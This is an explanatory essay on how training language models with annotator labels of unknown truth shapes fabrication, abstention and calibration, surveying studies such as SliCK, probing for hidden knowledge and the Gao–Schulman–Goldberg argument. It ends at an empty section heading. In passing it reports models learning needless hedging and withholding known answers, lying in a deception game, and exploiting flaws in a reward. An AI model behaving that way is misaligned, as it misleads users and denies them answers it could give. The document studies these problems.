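# Training AI models on labels whose truth the annotators do not know

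## What annotators know, what models know, and what is true

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their behaviour from examples that people have written or graded. Researchers call these people annotators, and use the same word for a model that does this job instead. The annotator's answer, verdict or rating for an example is called its label. Training treats labels as correct, though often nobody has checked them. An annotator may give the date of a treaty from memory, or pick the better of two medical explanations without the expertise to judge either. A label is unverified if the annotator does not know whether it is true, even if it turns out to be correct.

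A model trained on labels whose truth the annotators do not know may learn a fact, if the label states one. It may learn to answer confidently regardless of the evidence it has, or it may learn the beliefs that annotators share, or when to say "I don't know". What it learns depends partly on whether the label is true. It also depends on whether the model could already give the answer before training, which annotators almost never know.

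### Where annotators enter the training of a model

Developers build a language model in stages. The largest is pretraining, which does not involve annotators. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, and nobody records which facts it learned. The result is a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

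*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant. The researchers hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, they trained GPT-3 to reproduce answers the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher-scoring answers.

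The contractors' opinions reach the final model indirectly. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) describes the procedure as a chain of approximations, any of which can move the result further from what the developers wanted.

The list of stages has since grown. The blogger kalomaze, in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, adds "mid-training" on concentrated, high-quality text, and reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes, where a program can check the model's result. Annotators matter less in that kind of reinforcement learning, though somebody still has to supply the answer key the program checks against. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, gains in capability now come increasingly from the stages after pretraining.

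Few examples look like quiz questions. In the ranking data for OpenAI's model, 12.4% of prompts were open questions, while 45.6% asked for some kind of text. Facts appear in such data incidentally, in the third sentence of an essay or the second item of a list, where neither the writer nor a checker is thinking about them as facts.

### Two kinds of ignorance

An annotator may lack knowledge about the world or about the model. For example, an annotator might be asked "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The capital of Toledo, in southern Belize, is Punta Gorda, but someone who knows a little about Belize might well answer Belmopan, the national capital.

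Suppose an annotator labels a question about Belize with the answer "Punta Gorda", which the annotator knows and the model has already learned. Training on this label teaches the model to answer questions of this form briefly and directly with the answer it already has, but teaches it nothing new about Belize.

If the same annotator's label is used to train a model with no information about Toledo District, the label is still true, but nothing the model has learned favours Punta Gorda over any other town. With enough repetition, the model will learn the fact. It may also learn to name a town whenever a question asks for one, whether or not anything supports the name. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this worry in a 2023 talk. In his example, as The Decoder reported it, training a model to give the correct title of the Han Solo spin-off film would teach it to make things up if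 its pretraining text did not contain the answer.

If the model knows the answer and the annotator does not, the annotator may wrongly write "Belmopan", and training then pushes the model away from the correct answer. One such example has little effect, but many may teach the model to give the answer annotators tend to believe. If a more scrupulous annotator writes "I don't know", the model learns to decline a question it could have answered. Schulman also warned that labels that conflict with what a model knows can lead it to withhold information. If the annotator guesses "Punta Gorda" and happens to be right, the label has exactly the same effect as if the annotator had known the answer, because training uses only the words.

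In the remaining case, neither the annotator nor the model knows the answer. A guessed label then teaches the model to give answers it has no basis for, along with either a falsehood ("Belmopan") or, by luck, a truth ("Punta Gorda"). "I don't know" is the best label available here, but the annotator wrote it because they didn't know enough about Belize, and would have written the same for a model that knew the answer.

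An annotator who doesn't know a fact about Belize can look it up in an atlas, but an atlas won't help them work out what the model knows. Even a correct guess about one model may be wrong for the next, because developers reuse the same examples on base models that have retained different facts. Schulman pointed out that having another model write the examples doesn't solve this problem, since the model that writes them and the model that learns from them may know different things.

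An annotator who feels certain of a wrong answer does not know the right one, and a model can be in the same position. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that what it calls a base model's knowledge may include false beliefs. When the annotator and the model share a mistake, the label matches what the model would have produced anyway, so nothing in the training process reveals the mistake.

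### Error, guess, fabrication, lie and forgetting

Researchers often use "hallucination" for false answers that come about in different ways. An error is any false answer, whatever its cause. If a model learned "Belmopan" from a mistaken web page in pretraining and gives that answer every time, it makes an error, even though it has some grounds for the answer. An answer based on partial grounds, such as "probably Punta Gorda, since it is the main town in the south", is a guess even if it turns out to be right.

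A model fabricates when it states an answer as fact without having grounds for it. For example, a model with no information about a place called Benedict fabricates if it says without hedging that Benedict is in Louisiana. A model lies when it has the true answer but gives a different one in order to mislead. In a game of deception, for instance, it might tell its opponent "Belmopan" although it answers "Punta Gorda" to the same question in a neutral setting.

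Factual forgetting occurs when a model answers a question correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterward. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place an invented city, "Bergadena", in Greece. The model then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan, which did not appear in any label.

The distinctions between error, fabrication, forgetting and lying matter because each requires different evidence. A reference book is enough to show an error. Showing fabrication also requires finding out what information the model had, and showing forgetting requires having questioned the model before training. Showing a lie requires evidence that the model has the correct information and that the false answer serves to mislead. Published counts of hallucinations can therefore measure quite different things.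 Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, which would exclude a fabricated location for Benedict. Becker and colleagues would include it because they count generated claims that contradict the facts.

Guesses also bring in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct:

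Pr(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration does not require knowledge. A model that has no information about where small American towns are could name one of the fifty states at random, state 2% confidence each time, and be well calibrated. If it gave the same answers with full confidence, it would be fabricating, even though its accuracy would be the same.

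### How researchers decide that a model knows a fact

Asking a model a question once gives only weak evidence of whether it knows the answer, because the reply can change with the wording of the prompt or by chance. Chance enters through sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token.

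In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) built a scheme called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) around this variation. They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S and questions from EntityQuestions, a set that other researchers had generated from the Wikidata database. Because a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they put four solved questions of the same type before each real one (4-shot prompting). For example, before asking what Ron Konopka does for a living (he is a geneticist), they listed four other people with their occupations.

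For each type of question, they drew ten random sets of four examples. With each set, they took one greedy answer (temperature 0) and 16 sampled answers (temperature 0.5) to each question, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. They used the proportion of correct answers in each group to estimate a quantity they call P_Correct, then used the two estimates to sort the questions into four categories.

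| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | What the model produced | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan with some prompts, Punta Gorda with others | 23% |
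| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

More than a third of the questions were Unknown to the model, but the proportion varied widely by type of question. In the training portion, about 53% of questions about where a person was born were Unknown, compared with about 5% of questions about which country a place is in.

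The question about the capital of Toledo District falls between the two extremes. PaLM 2-S named the right town or the wrong one depending on which four unrelated examples came first, so the model's knowledge of the answer is a matter of degree. Testing with ten prompts helps detect such partial knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer, more of the questions they classed as Unknown turned out to be answerable after fine-tuning.

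The scheme can underestimate or overestimate what a model knows. It marks an answer correct only if the words match the reference exactly. Of 100 failed answers the researchers examined, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were correct but more or less specific than the reference. For example, a model that answered "Minnesota" to the question about Benedict would fail, even though Hubbard County is in Minnesota. The scheme also counts a fact as Known if the model answers correctly even once in 170 attempts. The researchers reason that a model which sometimes produces the answer must have some association with the fact. That is convincing for an obscure birthplace, but a model could guess the right country by luck when there are only about 200 to choose from.

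Ordinary training examples are harder to classify because they are paragraphs long. Becker and colleagues split each answer into single claims and had a second model write five questions about every claim that called for factual or procedural knowledge. The base model then answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that entailed it and no more than two produced an answer that contradicted it. The examples came from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations from 2023. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from 2025, could consistently recall 79.4% of the claims. The contributors could not have known which claims it would fail to recall consistently, since they wrote their answers two years before the model existed.

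### Facts that a model holds and fails to recall

In all these tests, knowing a fact means being able to produce it. That seems wrong for people, who sometimes have a name on the tip of their tongue, and there is evidence that it is not quite right for models either.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge by how well it ranks answers instead of by which answer it produces. The researchers gathered many right and wrong answers to a question and scored each one. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. An outside score can be, for example, the probability that the model would generate the answer. An inside score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers train on the model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones.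 If the inside score ranks answers better than any outside score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability close to zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs. The probe did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" highest overall.

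Across about 1,700 questions and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the inside score beat the best outside score by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, 1,000 samples contained no correct answer in any wording, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. SliCK, with its 170 attempts, would almost certainly classify such facts as Unknown.

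"Knowledge" overstates some of this. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" above the other answers, but only at 0.465, which means it rated the answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The researchers also had to add that answer to the list themselves, and picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well. Still, the researchers kept the test facts out of the probe's training data, so the ranking must have drawn on some information about the Volvo bus in the model itself.

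Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* without access to models' internals, so they could test the leading commercial systems. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it. To test encoding, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in more than half of its attempts at either task. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. One pair might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its attempts.

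GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. Without any intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The definitions explain less well why the gap is so much larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. Reversed questions were also harder, but mainly when the model had to produce the answer. In multiple-choice form, they were no harder than the others.

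Models can recover many of these facts if they reason before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. This seems odd at first, because recalling where a band first played doesn't require working anything out.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on one set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation alone. The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning,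 it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then switched reasoning off again and gave the model the list of kings with the tenth removed, and it still answered correctly. When given meaningless filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

A model that recalls related facts to reach an answer may invent some of them. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of reasoning passages with no false statement led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one. Hard questions account for some of that difference, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared passages about the same question. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and concluded that the models do not, by default, reason in the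 way that best retrieves their own facts.

This complicates the four combinations of annotator and model. An annotator who gives Gemma the label "Volvo Buses" is teaching it an unknown fact by SliCK's standard, but by the probe's standard Gemma already has the fact and the label may help bring it out. The limited evidence suggests that such facts seldom surface on their own. After fine-tuning on other questions, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Fine-tuning experiments therefore call a fact known if the model can produce it under repeated questioning before training starts, and unknown if it cannot. For a model that reasons before it answers, running the same test with reasoning switched on would probably reclassify some unknown facts as known.

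## The argument that imitating human answers teaches fabrication

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg have each argued that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to fabricate, even if every label is correct, because annotators don't know what the model knows. Gao, an AI researcher, gave a mathematical version of the argument in December 2021, and Schulman gave a simpler one in his Berkeley talk in April 2023. Goldberg restated Schulman's version the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) and added steps he thought Schulman had left unstated.

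The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the answers annotators write contain facts that the model lacks.
2. Training rewards the model for producing these answers anyway.
3. The model generalises from them, and so learns to answer other questions without having grounds for an answer.
4. Nobody knows which facts the model lacks, so nobody can remove the harmful examples.

Schulman pictured a pretrained network as a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. In one of his examples, reported by The Decoder, the question is "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the label is "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that link, so the model learns only to output it. In the Han Solo example, the label is "Solo", which no function can read off the graph if the graph does not contain that title.

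The Star Wars label fits both the rule of giving the answer stored in the graph and the rule of giving something of the right type whenever a question asks for it. The "Solo" label fits only the second rule. A training set of only known facts would therefore fit both rules, while each unknown fact is evidence against the first, which is the rule the developers want.

Conversely, Schulman argued that a teacher less informed than the model can train it to withhold knowledge it has. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) illustrates this with the label "I don't know".

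### Imitating someone who has seen more

Gao's version starts with a person who has information that the model lacks. Call this hidden information *h* and the person's answer *x*. The model sees the question but not *h*, so the best it can do is to average over everything *h* might have been:

P(*x*) = Σ_*h* P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*).

Here P(*h*) is the probability the model gives to each possible value of *h* before it answers, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability that a person who had seen *h* would write *x*. Sampling an answer from P(*x*) gives exactly the same results as drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's prior and then answering as the person would have after seeing it. The person's confidence came from having seen *h*, and the model copies that confidence even though it only guessed *h*.

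Suppose a model has to name the capitals of many small districts. For each district, it gives one town a 60% probability of being the capital and another town 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. The annotators know all the capitals and write only the name. Then 60% of the labels name the more probable town, 40% name the other, and none expresses doubt.

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to stating the favoured town and the other town, its average loss is

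*L* = −0.6 ln *q*₁ − 0.4 ln *q*₂.

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q*₁ is 0.6 and *q*₂ is 0.4. A model that kept the same proportions but moved a tenth of its probability to "I'm not sure" would have a loss of about 0.78. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I'm not sure" towards zero, even though doubt is justified.

After training, a model that samples its answers names the favoured town 60% of the time and is wrong in 40% of those cases. It names the other town 40% of the time and is wrong in 60% of those. Its total error rate is

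0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48%.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the likelier town, would be wrong 40% of the time. That is eight percentage points less than sampling, but the answers would sound just as certain. An answer of "Probably the first town, but possibly the second" would favour the wrong town just as often, but the reader would know it might be wrong. If the model had ten equally likely candidates, sampling and greedy decoding would both be wrong 90% of the time, so only a change of wording would help.

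The hidden information can also concern ability rather than facts about the world. In one of Gao's examples, a person with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask for clarification. A model that imitates this person asks just as rarely, even if it needs clarification much more often. In another, the person and the model see the same sum and can use a calculator for a small penalty. A model that imitates the person will use the calculator too rarely if it is worse at mental arithmetic than the person, and too often if it is better. A model that knows more than the person may even gather information and then ignore it, making as poor a decision as the person would. Gao considered this less dangerous than overconfidence, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

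Developers could in principle put everything the annotator knew into the prompt, which would eliminate *h*. Gao thought this impractical because people rely on so much unstated knowledge. He worried most that developers wouldn't notice an omission, because if they forget one item, the model guesses it and the output looks the same as before.

### Guesses that become evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) noted the same equivalence between sampling an answer and sampling the hidden variable two months before Gao did. It mainly examined what happens when a model goes on to reason from an answer it has just made up.

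The paper's example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is. It reasonably picks each box with probability 1/2. But in every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was in box 1. Once the model has opened box 1 itself, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the right probability is still 1/2.

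Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To correct it, they treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize is. In their notation, P(θ | do(*a*)) = P(θ), where θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the model's choice. This requires knowing what caused what in the training data, which a collection of questions and answers does not record.

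*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes similar cases. In one, a stock trader with private information profits on every trade, so a model simulating the trader predicts a profit from any trade it makes, though it is as likely to lose as to profit. In another, a model states that somebody called Maxwell wrote a document, then predicts the next words from text that includes this claim. This could make fabrication worse in long answers than in quizzes, because a model that has written "The capital is Belmopan" may go on to describe the district offices there.

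### Learning the fact or learning the habit

Goldberg considered the objection that a model trained on the answer "Solo" may learn only that the film is called *Solo*. He thought memorising a single answer does no harm but is of little use, because developers fine-tune a model so that it will answer questions outside the training set. If they achieve this by training on answers the model has no grounds for, he argued, they have taught it to make things up. He wrote that supervised training teaches the model to "lie", though "fabricate" would be more accurate.

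Goldberg also wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. Gao's equation holds for a model that predicts its annotators as well as its information allows, but it doesn't show whether a few thousand examples give a real network a general habit, memorised answers, or some of each. Repetition makes memorising easier, and Ouyang and colleagues went through their roughly 13,000 demonstrations 16 times.

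KastanDay, commenting on Goldberg's essay, raised a related objection. Schulman's picture, in which a small function reads from a fixed graph, seems to fit fine-tuning that changes only the last layers of a network. But developers commonly adjust all the parameters, or use methods that make small changes throughout the network. Such training could add "Solo" to the graph itself, much as pretraining would have done, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie.

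Another commenter, disperaller, replied with an example. Even if fine-tuning stores the population of every country in the training set, the model still lacks the figures for all the other countries, but it has seen many examples in which a question about population gets a number. It seems right to me that fine-tuning can add some facts and teach a habit at the same time. But the reply assumes that the habit of answering with a number carries over to the other countries, which is the point in dispute.

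The claim about pretraining is also doubtful. A base model learns by predicting text from people who knew things it does not, so Gao's equation applies to it too. Gao reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already made up facts in this way. If so, the tendency exists before fine-tuning, which may strengthen it or leave it in place. A training set with no unknown facts would not necessarily remove it.

### What InstructGPT's results measured

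The most direct empirical objection came from the commenter eminorhan, who pointed to OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, the assistant that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3. If imitation teaches fabrication and reinforcement learning corrects it, the model should have fabricated more after supervised fine-tuning and less after reinforcement learning. The figures in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which combine several model sizes, seem to show the reverse.

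| Model | Rate of made-up information (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.414 | 0.224 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.078 | 0.206 |
| After reinforcement learning (InstructGPT) | 0.172 | 0.413 |

Another commenter replied that the supervised model had the lower rate of made-up information only at the largest size. A better reply is that the measure has little to do with the argument. Ouyang and colleagues counted made-up information only in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing beyond a text in the prompt. An annotator who summarises a news article has read the same article as the model, so there is no hidden *h*, and the demonstrations show the model how to keep to its source. Goldberg had excluded such tasks, along with creative writing, and confined his argument to questions that the model must answer from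 its own knowledge.

The TruthfulQA scores do concern the model's own knowledge, and they rose after reinforcement learning. But its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model that repeats a popular myth is making an error rather than fabricating, so the scores are weak evidence of what the model does when it has no information.

The detailed TruthfulQA results are harder to reconcile with the argument. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers 28.4% of the time, and answers both true and informative 25.1% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 51.5% and 27.1%, so nearly all of the gain in true answers came from uninformative ones. Imitating these annotators apparently made the model more evasive on such questions, so demonstrations can teach caution as well as confidence.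 These figures do not show whether the model is cautious where it lacks knowledge.

### Finding out what the model lacks

Goldberg and Schulman both assumed that annotators cannot know what a model knows. This is hard to dispute for annotators at work, but developers can test what the base model knows before they train it. Becker and colleagues did this and rewrote the training answers to fit what their models knew. The models then made fewer false claims, but they also covered fewer facts and refused more questions they could have answered. The researchers say that large training sets would need a more efficient way of probing the model.

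FLAME, a method from Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues (2024), relies on letting the model write its own training answers, in the hope that it will draw only on what it knows. In tests by Becker and colleagues, models trained with FLAME were no more factual than models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A model that already fabricates can presumably include fabrications in the training answers it writes.

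Copying answers from a stronger model makes the mismatch worse. Schulman applied the argument to Alpaca, a small model trained on answers from an OpenAI model, and predicted that it would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that such a model may decline questions it could answer, because the stronger model did not know those facts.

### Reinforcement learning as the proposed cure

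Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning for questions of fact. A model may guess correctly at first and learn to keep guessing, but he expected made-up answers to be wrong so often that low scores would eventually train it to stop. It would then answer from information it had learned, or abstain. Because a model that never produces "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it, he suggested first teaching the phrase by supervised fine-tuning, then using reinforcement learning to adjust how often the model uses it.

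Schulman similarly thought that demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but that only reinforcement learning would teach it when to do these things. He thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. InstructGPT's answers show that it is hard to teach a model when to express uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their annotators had rewarded hedging because the instructions told them to reward humility.

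Gao agreed that reward favours calibration, since an overconfident or underconfident model gets less reward than it could, but he was concerned that a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward. All three proposals also need graders to give made-up answers lower scores, which is hard when the graders cannot check the answers.

### When the annotator is guessing too

In the original argument, the annotator has good reason to be confident and the model does not. When the label is unverified, the annotator may not have good reason either. Gao's equation still applies, but *h* now stands for what the annotator believed, which may be false.

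In the example of the district capitals, suppose that the annotators are right only 70% of the time, whichever town is the capital, and still write the name without qualification. The share of labels naming the model's favoured town falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. A model that samples its answers to match is wrong 0.54 × 0.4 + 0.46 × 0.6 = 49.2% of the time, up from 48% when the annotators knew every capital. The increase is small because the model had so little information to begin with.

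The damage is greater where the model already knew the answer. If it is certain of a country's capital but 30% of the labels for such questions are wrong, a model that imitates the annotators perfectly will answer wrongly 30% of the time. Greedy decoding would still pick the right capital if the errors were random, but not if most annotators made the same mistake.

Guessing also changes what a model can learn from the wording of the labels. When knowledgeable annotators write flat statements and hedge only where they lack knowledge, the training set links confident wording to knowledge and hedging to its absence. Annotators who state their guesses flatly remove that distinction. Honest hedging preserves it, but the model then learns to imitate the annotators' doubt. This is probably better than nothing, since facts that are obscure to people are often harder for models to recall too. It fails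 when the gaps in what the model can recall don't match the gaps in the annotators' knowledge, as when the training data includes a great deal about Belize and the annotators have read little about it.

OpenAI generally told its annotators to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Such a rule can reduce guessing about the world, but it doesn't address annotators' ignorance of what the model knows, because an expert who knows the answer has no reason to skip the question.

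### Results that would count against the argument

An experiment could refute the argument. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model on equally many true answers in the same format, one on facts the original model could recall and the other on facts it could not. They would then test both copies on a separate set of facts that the original model could not recall. If the argument is right, the copy trained on unfamiliar facts should state more false answers without hedging. If the two copies behave alike, the habit of answering without knowledge does not generalise, and the model has at most memorised its examples.

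If the argument is right, replacing true labels with plausible false ones for facts the model doesn't know should make little difference to how often it fabricates on other questions, since it has no grounds for either label. A large difference would suggest that the truth of a label matters in a way the argument overlooks. For instance, the model might have some information about the true answer even though it can't give that answer when asked.

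Replacing the labels for facts the model doesn't know with "I don't know" should reduce fabrication, and Gekhman and colleagues have tried this. Using that label for facts the model does know should make it withhold answers to other questions it could have answered. If researchers train two models with different gaps in their knowledge on the same set of labels, each should learn to fabricate from the labels that fall in its own gaps.

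Gao's equation also predicts which false answers a model will give. Where the model cannot tell one question from another, its sampled answers should match the mix of training labels for questions of that kind. If a fifth of the labels for obscure birthplaces were "London", about a fifth of its answers about other obscure birthplaces should be "London" too.

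## What models say about things they were never taught

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a claim closely related to Gao's prediction that a model's false answers will match the mix of its training labels. They changed the fine-tuning labels on questions a model could not already answer reliably, then looked at how it answered other questions beyond its knowledge.

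Kang and colleagues call such questions unfamiliar. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They tested the base model by showing it a few solved examples and then the question. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. These standards are looser than SliCK's. A model that gets a trivia question right five times out of 12 clearly has some information about it, but they would still call the question unfamiliar.

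### The blind guess

When a model trains on a familiar example, it can reduce its loss by using an association it already has. An unfamiliar example offers no such association, and memorising the answers one by one is hard. The model can still reduce its loss by finding the single distribution of responses that does best across all the unfamiliar examples together. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

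P_unf(*y*) = argmin over P(*y*) of Σ L(P(*y*), *s*ᵢ).

Here *y* is a possible response, *s*ᵢ is the label or reward for example *i*, L is the loss, and the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. The guess P(*y*) does not depend on the question. The hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and later defaults to it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess matches the proportions of the labels on the unfamiliar examples, as the best guess did for the district capitals. If half the labels are B and half are C, a model that gives each of them a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over all four letters.

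Taken literally, the formula is too simple for open questions. A model whose guess ignored the question would sometimes answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for a capital, but real models usually make up an answer of the right kind. Gao's equation handles this better because it averages only over the information the model lacks. The difference hardly matters in a multiple-choice exam, where every question has the same four possible answers.

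### Half B and half C

For the MMLU test, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on a set of questions that was half familiar and half unfamiliar. In one set, the labels were spread evenly over the four letters for both kinds of question. In the other, the labels were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones.

Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the copy trained on evenly spread labels moved towards giving each letter the same probability. The other copy moved towards giving B and C a probability of 50% each.

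This copy must have had some way of telling familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. B made up a quarter of the training labels on familiar questions and half of those on unfamiliar ones, or 37.5% of the whole set. If the copy had learned only the overall frequency of each letter, its share of B answers would have settled near that figure. Instead, its answers to unfamiliar questions approached the mix of labels on unfamiliar questions alone.

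### Where the "I don't know" labels go

The TriviaQA test used three sets of labels. The last two contained the same proportion of "I don't know" labels, but in different places.

| Labels on familiar questions | Labels on unfamiliar questions | What the model did on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answers | Gave more and more false answers |
| True answers | "I don't know" | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
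| True answers, with "I don't know" at random | True answers, with "I don't know" at random | Said "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The model learned when to say "I don't know" only if that label appeared on questions it could not answer itself. Labels that annotators write because they don't know the answer fall somewhere between the targeted and the random ones, depending on how many of the same facts the annotators and the model lack.

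In the published version of the same paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on TriviaQA with another open model, Mistral 7B. They also acknowledge that the blind guess describes a model's answers to entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

The test supports the prediction that "I don't know" labels on unknown facts reduce fabrication. It does not show that true answers to unfamiliar questions cause fabrication, because it did not include a model trained only on true answers to familiar questions. Such a model might have fabricated just as often, since nothing in its training would have taught it to abstain.

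Every TriviaQA label that gave an answer gave the correct one. The model's false answers therefore show what happens when the model doesn't know the answer but the label is correct. They are not evidence of what happens when the annotators don't know the answer either and their labels may be false.

### Guessing under two reward schemes

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever response earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong answer. The first also gave −3 for abstaining, while the second gave 0. On MMLU, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E.

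A random guess among four letters earns an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75, so guessing is better than abstaining if abstaining earns −3, but worse if it earns 0. The same applies to open trivia questions, where even a guess with a 1% chance of being right averages −2.95, which is still above −3.

The trained models behaved as these calculations predict. On unfamiliar questions, models that lost three points for abstaining increasingly guessed, while models that lost no points for it increasingly abstained. Supervised fine-tuning came first, as Goldberg had suggested, and taught the models to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions and 40% of TriviaQA questions.

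Neither scheme requires anyone to know what the model knows, because both apply the same reward rule to every question. Both still need a correct answer key, so they don't help when annotators don't know the answers.

### Reward models that guess too

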